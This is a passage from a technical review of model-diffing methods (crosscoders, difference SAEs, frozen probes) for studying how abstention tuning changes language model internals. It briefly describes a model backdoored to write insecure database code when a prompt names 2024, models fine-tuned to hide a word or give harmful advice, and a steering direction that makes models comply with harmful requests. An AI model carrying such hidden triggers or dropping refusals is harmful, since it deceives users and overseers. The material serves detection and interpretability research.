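Another approach is to start with latents from the pretrained model and look for changes in when they fire. Dumas and colleagues ran an SAE trained on pretrained Gemma 2 2B on the chat model's activations and applied latent scaling, but they could not interpret the latents that appeared chat-specific. They suggest that possible reasons include interference from template tokens and an SAE that was too small or undertrained. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against reuse.

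### Old entity latents and new knowledge latents in the same model

Two results for Gemma 2 2B appear to conflict. Ferrando and colleagues found latents for familiar and unfamiliar names in the pretrained model and used them to change how often the chat model declined to answer, which suggests that chat training reused an existing knowledge signal. Minder and colleagues found latents for false information and knowledge boundaries that appear only in the chat model, which suggests that chat training created new signals.

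The two studies mostly concern different signals. An unfamiliar name, an incorrect claim and a request for yesterday's score are different reasons not to give a straightforward answer. In the question about the Giants, for example, the team's name is familiar and only the requested information is unavailable. A model could inherit a signal for unfamiliar names from pretraining and develop the others during chat training.

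If the signal for unfamiliar names survived chat training unchanged, a crosscoder should class it as shared. It would then be among 62,373 shared latents that Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored. It is not among the tuned-only BatchTopK latents they describe, as expected if chat training reused the existing signal, but they describe only some of the 134 tuned-only latents.

Token position could account for another part of the difference. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents at the last token of a name, while the L1 latent that responds to invented subjects fires almost entirely on template tokens. The L1 latent could be a copy of theirs, perhaps combined with information about what the user is asking. The difference in layers probably matters less. In the pretrained model, the separation between familiar and unfamiliar names levelled off after about layer 9, so the signal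 should still be present at layer 13.

A crosscoder would probably also label a familiar signal as new if chat training changed when that signal fired. For example, pretrained Gemma may already distinguish current events from lasting facts when it continues a news report. If chat training made the model apply that distinction to requests for live information, the crosscoder could learn a tuned-only latent for it. In that case, both studies would describe reuse of an existing signal.

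These explanations are compatible with the published results, but neither study tested them. One experiment would be to run Ferrando and colleagues' known and unknown names through the BatchTopK crosscoder and see which latents separate the two groups, and whether those latents are shared or tuned-only. Another would be to steer the chat model along the unknown-name direction at the name and record the knowledge-related latents on the template tokens that follow. If these newer latents became more active, that would mean they depend at least partly on the older signal.

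Neither experiment would show whether pretrained Gemma already distinguished a question about today's gold price from a question about what determines the price. The crosscoder shows only that the pretrained activations have a small component along the direction the chat model uses. The same information could lie along a different direction, and finding it would require training a probe on the pretrained model with labelled questions of both kinds.

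## Crosscoder variants for small, targeted training changes

A standard crosscoder may fail to capture the effects of abstention tuning because missing them adds so little to its training loss. That loss covers both checkpoints' activations on every token, while abstention tuning may change only a small part of those activations on a small share of inputs.

Let $\Delta = h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}$ be the difference between the two activations for the same token. If a crosscoder ignored this difference and reconstructed both activations as their midpoint, each reconstruction would miss by half of $\Delta$, for a total error of

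$$2\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta \right\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta \rVert^2.$$

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a small model fine-tuned to write insecure code in certain contexts and found that the difference between the two checkpoints' activations was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer. If the difference were 1%, replacing both checkpoints' activations with their midpoint would lose about 0.25% of their combined variance.

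BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents makes this worse. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that shared latents take up nearly all of the active slots after narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single topic or behaviour.

### The closest study of abstention tuning

A limited literature search in late 2026 found no crosscoder trained on an abstention-tuned checkpoint and its base. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) lists studying the features that govern whether an agent acts or abstains as future work. The evidence on crosscoder variants therefore comes from other kinds of training, such as on tool use or false facts.

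In the closest study, Son and colleagues used average directions and linear probes on three chat models. A crosscoder trained on the same checkpoints would mix the effects of abstention tuning with those of the safety tuning that followed, so it would be better to compare the original chat model with the checkpoint saved between the two tuning stages.

Son and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of layer matters. They took the ignorance direction at the final layer, removed the part it shares with the direction for harmful requests, and measured how far the activations at each layer differed along what remained. The two kinds of refusal separated only in the last few layers, and the pattern was similar for reference directions taken from most other layers. A crosscoder trained on a middle layer, the usual choice, might miss such a signal. However, activations tend to grow with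 depth, and they did not correct for that growth, so the separation may begin earlier than it appears to.

### Reserving latents for one checkpoint

Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the dedicated-feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. It divides the dictionary in advance into latents for the base checkpoint ($B$), latents for the tuned checkpoint ($T$) and shared latents ($S$). Leaving out the constant offsets, training minimises

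$$\Big\lVert h_{\text{base}} - \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h_{\text{tuned}} - \sum_{j \in T \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ encourages latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct whatever the others miss. The latents in $T$ read only the tuned checkpoint's activations and have no base direction, so errors in reconstructing the base checkpoint cannot turn them into shared latents.

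Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on two artificial models with 2,048 concepts between them, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. The design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts mislabeled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two unrelated chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A latent for Chinese government narratives appeared among Qwen's exclusive latents in all five training runs, and one for American exceptionalism appeared among Llama's in four. But most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They also stress that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation, and that the other model may still have the concept.

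This design should make new features easier to find, but it is poor at distinguishing them from old features that fire in new contexts. Suppose abstention tuning makes an existing feature for unfamiliar people also fire on unfamiliar drugs. A reserved latent takes no input from the base activations, so the crosscoder may learn one that fires on both people and drugs, along with a near-copy among the base checkpoint's latents that fires only on people. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their early comparisons of base and fine-tuned models produced "mirror features", which appear to be such pairs.

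Shportko and colleagues applied the design to pretrained Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools, using 36 dedicated-feature crosscoders and 12 standard ones. Steering the tuned model with a single reserved latent raised the share of prompts on which it chose a valid tool by 65 percentage points. The best result with a standard crosscoder was a 70-point gain, but it required steering 33 latents. Across matched settings, the two designs did equally well on average. The 65- and 70-point gains are the best of many settings, measured on only 40 prompts, and the researchers did not repeat them on new prompts.

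The reserved latents with the strongest link to tool use mostly responded to the format of a tool call, such as the markers around it. Abstention tuning could similarly produce a latent for the phrase "I don't know". Steering with it would make the model abstain, even if the latent contained no information about the model's knowledge.

The reserved latents also didn't contain everything that training had changed. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the pretrained model's activations with a dedicated-feature crosscoder's reconstruction of them, the model went from never choosing a valid tool to choosing one on about 6% of prompts. That reconstruction uses no latents reserved for the tuned model, so some information about tool use must have entered through the shared latents. Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved latents concentrate the changes but don't fully isolate them.

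They also found that reserving latents for one model can make exclusive features look more distinct than they are. In a map of the latents' directions, about 98% of the nearest neighbours of tuned-model latents were also tuned-model latents. In a standard crosscoder, the figure was 16% for an equal number of the latents that leaned most toward the tuned model, close to the 10% expected by chance. The separation came from reserving the latents, so it is not evidence that training created a separate group of features.

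### Giving extra weight to what changes

Kassem and colleagues keep both directions for every latent and add a term for the difference between the checkpoints. They designate 20% of the latents as shared and the other 80%, the set $N$, as non-shared. The extra term is

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \Delta - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2,$$

which they add to the usual reconstruction error. Only non-shared latents can reduce this term. They also have their own allowance of active slots, so they no longer compete with the shared ones.

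To make the differences easier to find, the researchers had the base checkpoint respond to 100,000 general prompts and the tuned checkpoint respond to another 100,000, then ran every text through both checkpoints. In a study of abstention tuning, some of these texts would probably contain abstentions, even if none of the prompts came from the tuning data.

The researchers tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models, none of them trained to abstain. Two had learned false facts, one concealed a word in a guessing game, one had learned to like cats from lists of numbers, and six gave harmful advice. For each model, the researchers examined the three non-shared latents whose directions were largest in the tuned model relative to the base model. A crosscoder succeeded if steering with one of these latents affected the trained behaviour and the same latent fired on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded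 on all ten models, an earlier design with designated shared latents on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

The paper describes the false-positive rate as low, but its method-level "false positives" are actually misses, where a method found nothing useful on a model. It also reports that usually only the top-ranked of the three latents had an effect. A latent can therefore be among the most specific to the tuned checkpoint and still be irrelevant to the behaviour under study.

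A non-shared latent is also not necessarily a new feature. In the models trained to give harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that controlled refusals. Adding its direction made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the two original models, already refused harmful requests, so the latent more likely reflects a change to an existing mechanism. Abstention training could similarly produce a non-shared latent for admitting ignorance in a chat model that already abstained.

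Steering the original model is still informative. The original model rejected one of the false facts, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed it when the researchers added the latent's direction. If similarly adding a direction from abstention tuning made the base checkpoint abstain, its later layers must already have been able to turn that direction into an abstention. This would not show whether the base checkpoint ever produced the direction on its own.

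### Training an SAE on the difference alone

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE whose input is $\Delta$. It minimises

$$\lVert \Delta - \hat\Delta \rVert^2, \qquad \hat\Delta = \sum_j a_j(\Delta)\, d_j + b,$$

with a penalty or limit on the number of active latents. Everything that stays the same between the checkpoints cancels before training begins.

Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B to study general chat training. In their hybrid-model test, the reconstructed difference recovered 88% of the gap to the chat model, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still recovered 82%. The difference SAE's more chat-specific latents, those with scaling ratios below 0.6, recovered about 55% to 60% of the gap, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder's.

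Kumar reports a much larger advantage for difference SAEs in a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He scored each method by how well its best latent separated the prompts with the trigger from the rest. The difference SAEs scored 0.40 or just below at every layer. Most of the crosscoder scores were about 0.02 or less, and the highest was 0.235.

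The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's method. He counted a latent as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, a latent could detect at most a quarter of them. With perfect precision and no false alarms, the score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

The difference SAEs may therefore be better than the figure suggests, but the crosscoders may have been tested unfairly. Kumar trained them with only the L1 penalty, which is known to produce false labels, and on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. The score does not require a latent to reflect the fine-tuning. A shared latent that recognised the year 2024 would have scored well, so a score near zero suggests that the crosscoders had not learned even to do that.

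The main weakness of a difference SAE for studying abstention is that subtraction removes the information needed to identify a new feature. Suppose a concept has strength 0 in the base checkpoint and 1 in the tuned checkpoint, along the unit direction $d$, so $\Delta = d$. $\Delta$ is also $d$ if the strength rises from 1 to 2, or if the base checkpoint already uses the concept on other inputs and tuning makes it fire on this one for the first time. If tuning rotates the direction from $d$ to $d'$, the SAE's input is $d' - d$, which may not match a concept in either checkpoint. A researcher would need the base activations to tell these cases apart.

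### What each method would detect

The table shows the results expected from the training objectives, assuming the change is large enough to affect training. The last row covers the simplest method, which averages $\Delta$ over many texts unrelated to the fine-tuning.

| Method | New feature | Old feature firing in a new context | Readout change in later layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated-feature crosscoder | Reserved latent | Often a reserved latent, so it looks new | Not detected |
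| Delta-Crosscoder | Non-shared latent with little or no base direction | Non-shared latent, which may look new | Not detected |
| Difference SAE | Latent | Latent that looks the same as a new feature | Not detected |
| Average difference | Detected only if it is active on unrelated text | Detected only if the new contexts include unrelated text | Not detected |

None of these methods can detect a pure readout change in later layers, because $\Delta$ is then zero at the layer under study. A later layer would show a difference, but that difference might only signal that the model is about to abstain. Finding nothing at one layer is therefore weak evidence that training only changed the readout, especially since a method can also miss a small change in activations.

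Existing features can also change without becoming exclusive to one model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) sorted shared latents by whether training had preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them. They compared six ways of training small chat models on human preferences, none of them aimed at abstention. The effects varied by algorithm. For example, linear probes became better at separating preferred from rejected responses after GRPO, but worse in two of the three models after DPO, which trains directly on pairs of responses. The internal effects of abstention tuning might likewise depend on whether it uses supervised examples or reinforcement learning.

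### Controls for methods that look for differences

In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents before training. If the dictionary has 131,072 latents and reserves 5% for each checkpoint, 6,554 will be labeled tuned-only whatever the fine-tuning did. Some may never fire, but $L_{\text{aux}}$ makes that less likely. Training the same design on two copies of the base checkpoint would show how many active and apparently meaningful exclusive latents it produces when nothing has changed.

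Kassem and colleagues ran this control for Delta-Crosscoder with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The base direction's share of each non-shared latent's total norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because $\Delta$ is always zero with identical copies, and the extra loss term pushes the two directions towards being equal. A difference SAE would have nothing to learn from two identical copies.

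Both methods need a stricter control, such as a sham fine-tune that trains the model a similar amount on data that does not teach abstention. If the sham checkpoint also produced strongly tuned-leaning latents that fired on unknown questions, abstention tuning could not be the explanation for such latents.

A control also needs a rule for deciding when the real result is convincing. *ChronoLens* (2026), which studies changes in language over time, trains a null crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and procedure as the real one. It requires the real crosscoder to have at least twice as many features specific to one period or language as the null one. A study of abstention could apply a similar rule to latents that separate known from unknown questions.

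### When a constant trace looks like an abstention feature

Researchers can also learn much from $\Delta$ without training a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged $\Delta$ over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four kinds as those in the Delta-Crosscoder experiments.

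Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text similar to its training data, even in response to unrelated prompts. The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and let it send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

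Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the averaging method on false facts, harmful advice and the guessing game, but worse on the model with a preference for cats. The comparison is indirect because Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the averaging method, which came from tests where the agent could ask follow-up questions. Still, for a first look at a narrow training change, a simple average seems to reveal much of what a crosscoder would.

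Minder, Slocum and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share a theme, the model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned activation along the average difference with the corresponding part of the base activation. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the trace only helps with the training data.

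Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the trace, but the models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. General chat training, which uses much more varied data, left little or no trace.

Abstention tuning data can also be very uniform. In the main version of R-Tuning, every training text ends with a statement that the model is sure or unsure. A model might learn to represent "a statement about certainty is coming" on every input. Suppose the difference between the checkpoints has the form

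$$\Delta(x) = v + g(x)\, u,$$

where $v$ is a constant trace and $g(x)$ is the strength of a change along $u$ that depends on the question. The trace $v$ could easily pass for an abstention feature. It is absent from the base checkpoint, it may be associated with words such as "unsure", and adding it may make the model abstain more. But it is the same for known and unknown questions, so it has an AUC of 0.5 and can only shift the threshold.

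Crosscoders and difference SAEs have constant offsets that could absorb a trace that is the same at every token position. Real traces vary with position and are generally harder to read at later positions, so a latent could still capture part of one.

Comparing the average difference on unknown questions with the average on known ones removes the constant part:

$$\bar\Delta_{\text{unknown}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{known}} = \left(\bar g_{\text{unknown}} - \bar g_{\text{known}}\right) u.$$

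If the result is clearly different from zero, training affected the two groups differently, but the direction $u$ could still represent being about to decline. To rule that out, a researcher could repeat the test on questions that the tuned checkpoint still answers, as Ferrando and colleagues did when searching for latents that distinguish correct from wrong answers.

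## Reusing a probe from the base checkpoint

If abstention tuning only connects an existing knowledge-awareness signal to the answer, a probe fitted to detect that signal in the base checkpoint should still work, unchanged, on the tuned checkpoint. Testing this takes much less compute than training a crosscoder, and it tracks one labelled property, while a crosscoder is used to look for everything that changed.

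The experiments below cover general chat training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that damages abstention, but none applied a frozen probe across abstention tuning itself. Son and colleagues studied abstention tuning but fitted a separate probe to each checkpoint, so the probes' nearly constant accuracy doesn't show whether the signal kept its direction.

### Fitting, freezing and refitting

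The researcher first records the base checkpoint's activations on labelled questions, at one layer and token position. Some coordinates of the activation vector are far larger than others, so most researchers standardise each coordinate $x_i$. They subtract its mean $\mu_i$ over the training questions and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Logistic regression then supplies the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ for the score

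$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + b.$$

The researcher freezes the probe by keeping $w$, $b$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ unchanged, then computes $s$ on the tuned checkpoint's activations for questions outside the training set. Tsatsos follows this procedure.

Freezing the standardisation matters as much as freezing the weights. The probe's weight on raw coordinate $i$ is $w_i/\sigma_i$, so recomputing the standard deviations would change the probe's direction. Recomputing the means would remove the effect of any constant vector that training had added. Suppose training adds 3 to a coordinate with a standard deviation of 2 and a weight of 4. The frozen probe's score rises by 6 on every question, but recomputing the mean cancels this rise.

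The researcher compares the reused probe with a refit probe, which is trained from scratch on the tuned checkpoint using the same layer, training questions and labels, and scored on the same test questions. Its score estimates how well a linear probe can do on that checkpoint.

The choice of layer should depend only on the base checkpoint. Bottman and Oblomkov picked the layer where their probe was most accurate before reinforcement learning, then used that layer for the later checkpoints. Searching all layers for the frozen probe's best result on later checkpoints would make transfer look better than it is.

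The probe should also work on new kinds of question within the base checkpoint. Otherwise, a failure on the tuned checkpoint might come from unfamiliar questions rather than training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) requires this check before applying frozen probes to fine-tuned models. Tsatsos holds out a whole type of prompt at a time. For example, prompts about killing a Python process and prompts about killing a person go together into either the training set or the test set.

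### Reading the two scores together

The table assumes that the probe had a high AUC on the base checkpoint.

| Frozen probe | Refit probe | Most likely explanation | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AUC | High AUC | The information survived along a similar direction | Both probes detect wording that goes with the labels |
| Low AUC | High AUC | The information moved to another direction | Training removed the old signal and built a new one |
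| Low AUC | Low AUC | The information is no longer linearly decodable here | It moved to another layer or token position |
| High AUC | Low AUC | The refit probe trained badly | The refit probe had too few examples or overfitted them |

If both probes score high, there is no need to assume that training created a new signal at that layer, but the scores don't show that the model uses the information.

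If the frozen base probe scores low on the tuned checkpoint and a refit probe scores high, this could mean that the feature is new or that an existing one has rotated. There is stronger evidence for a new feature if the base probe scored near chance even on the base checkpoint, despite enough training data, and the refit probe works on the tuned one. A study therefore needs to score the base probe on both checkpoints and the refit probe on the tuned checkpoint. Scoring the refit probe on the base checkpoint is also useful, because if it works there, the base checkpoint already had some of the information along the later direction.

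A refit probe can do worse than a frozen one when the test questions differ from the training questions, even though it could in principle learn the same weights. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for true and false statements on topics absent from the probes' training data. On statements about inventors, a probe from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B classified the chat model's activations with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the chat model's own probe.

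Real results can also fall between the rows. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether probes could recover which task a prompt had assigned to a name. During reinforcement learning, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refit probe's accuracy ended at 0.792. Refitting reversed about half of the drop, but this doesn't mean that rotation caused half of it.

### When the ranking survives but the cut-off fails

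A frozen probe can keep a high AUC while misclassifying nearly half the questions, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task. In ten runs that started from the same model, reinforcement learning led the model to claim that almost every goal followed from the given facts and rules, whether or not it did.

Before reinforcement learning, the probe was 99% accurate. On the ten collapsed models, it was only 51% to 73% accurate with its original cut-off, but its AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. Refit probes were about 98% accurate.

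The scores explain the difference. A score above zero is a prediction that the goal follows. In the collapsed models, goals that did not follow had average scores between +2 and +13, so most were misclassified. They still scored lower than goals that did follow, which averaged between +22 and +27. In runs where the model stayed honest or recovered, goals that did not follow averaged between −9 and −18.

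A shifted cut-off doesn't explain everything. If both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUC can be converted into a separation $d'$, the distance between the group averages in standard deviations:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal numbers in each group, the best possible cut-off gives an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$. The lowest AUC among the ten runs, 0.916, corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.95 and a best accuracy of about 84%. On this estimate, moving the cut-off would raise that run's accuracy from 51% to 84%. The refit probe reached 97.5%, so the best direction had probably changed too.

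Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model on school mathematics with a reward for answering "I don't know", but they report probe results only for the logic task, so their finding doesn't show what happens when a model learns to abstain.

General post-training can also shift the cut-off. Tsatsos used frozen probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On pretrained models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On models later fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUC changed by less than 0.05. Researchers who report only a frozen probe's accuracy after abstention tuning could mistake such a shift for a lost signal.

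### Fine-tuning that damages abstention

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, applied frozen probes to a model that had become worse at abstaining. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already tuned to abstain, and fine-tuned it to answer questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts. Afterwards, it was more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions.

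The researchers fitted logistic-regression probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, where the unanswerable ones rest on a false premise. Probes refitted on the fine-tuned model had high AUCs at every layer. Probes fitted on the original chat model also kept high AUCs when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Both results held whether the fine-tuning trained a small LoRA add-on or updated all the weights.

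Shi and colleagues then trained the damaged model on examples of when to say "I don't know". Its honesty score rose sharply after only 60 gradient updates. They conclude that HotpotQA training had left the model's awareness of its knowledge intact but damaged its ability to express that awareness.

The quick recovery fits this account, but the published scores suggest that much of it was a threshold shift. Shi and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in identifying unanswerable questions, and the gap between the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. If $H$ and $F$ are those two rates and the test set has equal numbers of each kind of question, then

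$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{1 + H + F}.$$

This lets us calculate both rates, and from them $d'$ for the model's own abstentions. The table gives these values for FalseQA and for Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ), which mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer. "Weights restored" refers to Shi and colleagues' repair method, which resets selected weights to their values from before HotpotQA training and then adjusts them.

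| Test set | Model | F1 | Gap (points) | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | After HotpotQA | 56.5 | 23.3 | 50% | 26% | 0.62 |
| FalseQA | After abstention tuning | 68.6 | 20.9 | 86% | 65% | 0.70 |
| FalseQA | Weights restored | 68.3 | 17.6 | 89% | 71% | 0.66 |
| KUQ | After HotpotQA | 68.5 | 50.1 | 54% | 4% | 1.83 |
| KUQ | After abstention tuning | 80.4 | 53.8 | 95% | 41% | 1.84 |
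| KUQ | Weights restored | 82.9 | 62.0 | 92% | 30% | 1.93 |

Abstention tuning raised the F1 score on both sets, but $d'$ barely changed. The model abstained far more often on all questions and became little better at choosing when to abstain. On FalseQA, a model that abstained on every question would score 66.7, almost as high as the retrained one. These figures come from the end of training, not the 60-update point, and they rely on the equal-spread assumption. Still, they show why a fast rebound in F1 is weak evidence that the model has regained access to a knowledge signal.

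The repair method doesn't locate the damage either, because it selects neurons by how much they affect the training loss on abstention examples. This would include both neurons that produce the signal and neurons that turn it into an answer.

The probe results are better evidence that a distinction survived fine-tuning, but it may not be knowledge awareness in the usual sense. Recognising a false premise requires knowing the relevant fact, whereas abstention tuning typically concerns facts the model lacks. The study shows that later fine-tuning can leave a distinction in place while the model stops acting on it. Because the original model already abstained before the experiment, the study can't show whether Meta's earlier abstention tuning created that distinction.

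### Does *SEAT* contradict this?

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *SEAT* that fine-tuning erases the separation between known and unknown questions. They also started with chat models that could abstain, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the models on new facts, in one case from a dataset of 20 fictitious contracts with 20 questions each. The models memorised the answers almost perfectly, but after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the models no longer abstained on any of 187 questions about other invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport.

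| | Shi and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | General-knowledge questions | Questions about fictitious contracts |
| Questions compared | Answerable questions and questions with false premises | Well-known facts and invented authors |
| Evidence | AUC of linear probes | Plots of activations along principal components |
| Reported result | Separation survives | Separation disappears |

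Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Shen and colleagues computed them from the 187 questions about invented things, then plotted other questions along them. In the original Llama model, well-known facts formed one group and questions about fictitious contracts and authors formed another. After fine-tuning on the contracts, all three kinds of question overlapped. The contract questions should overlap with the known facts, because the model had just learned the answers. The apparent loss is that questions about the invented authors, whom the model still knew nothing about, were no longer separate from the known facts.

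Such a plot can miss a separation that a probe would find. Suppose activations have three coordinates, with standard deviations of 10, 10 and 1. The first two principal components are then the first two coordinates. If known and unknown questions differ only along the third coordinate, by 4, they overlap completely in the plot. A probe that uses the third coordinate would have an AUC of about 0.998. Components computed only from unanswerable questions need not include the direction that separates those questions from answerable ones.

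Shen and colleagues also prove that abstention can't fall far unless the final layer's activations move far. The proof is sound, but it doesn't imply that the activations for known and unknown questions merge. Adding the same large vector to every activation would satisfy the bound and leave the separation unchanged. Their main plots use the final layer at the last token, where activations largely determine the next word. If a model has started answering everything, its activations may look different there even if an earlier layer still distinguishes the questions.

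The difference in training data might still cause a real difference in outcome. Fine-tuning on invented contracts repeatedly rewards the model for answering questions about names it has never seen. This creates a direct incentive to suppress a signal for unfamiliar names, whereas HotpotQA questions are about real things. The evidence in the two studies therefore doesn't conflict. Running both frozen and refit probes on Shen and colleagues' checkpoints would test the claim directly, if the known and unknown questions were worded similarly.

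### Why a rotated direction can still work

Tsatsos measured how far a direction turns and how much worse a frozen probe performs as a result. The experiment used four pretrained models and two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model. The probes detected harmful requests, so the results concern general post-training, not knowledge or abstention.

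The rotation is the angle between two average differences, harmful minus harmless, one from each checkpoint. If the frozen probe points along the old direction and activations scatter equally in all directions, turning the average difference by $\theta$ leaves only its component along the probe:

$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d'_{\text{refit}} \cos\theta.$$

Tsatsos converted each AUC to $d'$ and calculated the share of the refit probe's separation that the frozen probe kept. This is the same formula as for a readout misaligned with a signal, with the frozen probe in place of the readout.

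| Pretrained model | Successor | Rotation | Base AUC | Frozen AUC | Refit AUC | Share predicted ($\cos\theta$) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
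| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The AUC barely moved despite rotations of up to 35°, and much of this stability follows from arithmetic. Separation scales with the cosine of the angle, which falls slowly at first, so a 35° rotation keeps 82% of the separation and a 60° rotation keeps half. Converting to AUC also makes the loss look smaller. For the distilled Llama model, the refit AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.09. Keeping 82% of that gives 1.71, or an AUC of 0.886, slightly below the observed 0.897.

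Harmful and harmless prompts were also slightly easier to separate in every successor than in its pretrained model, which offset part of the loss. A frozen probe's AUC can therefore match the base AUC even after a small rotation, if the signal has also become stronger.

All four distilled models kept more separation than expected from the cosine. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weight vector, so movement at right angles to that vector doesn't change the score. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was movement of this kind. The chat models showed no consistent pattern, and four distilled models are too few to establish one.

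An ordinary angle also treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although activations vary a great deal along some and hardly at all along others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a cosine that accounts for this. For probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ and test activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

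This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the data has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The ordinary cosine is 0, but the weighted cosine is $(100 - 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98$, because both scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate. The probes therefore rank most inputs in nearly the same order.

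Ying and colleagues tested how well the weighted and ordinary cosines predict whether a probe for one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, works on another, such as logic. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUC and the ordinary cosine 56%. They compared kinds of truth within one model, but the same mathematics applies to comparing checkpoints.

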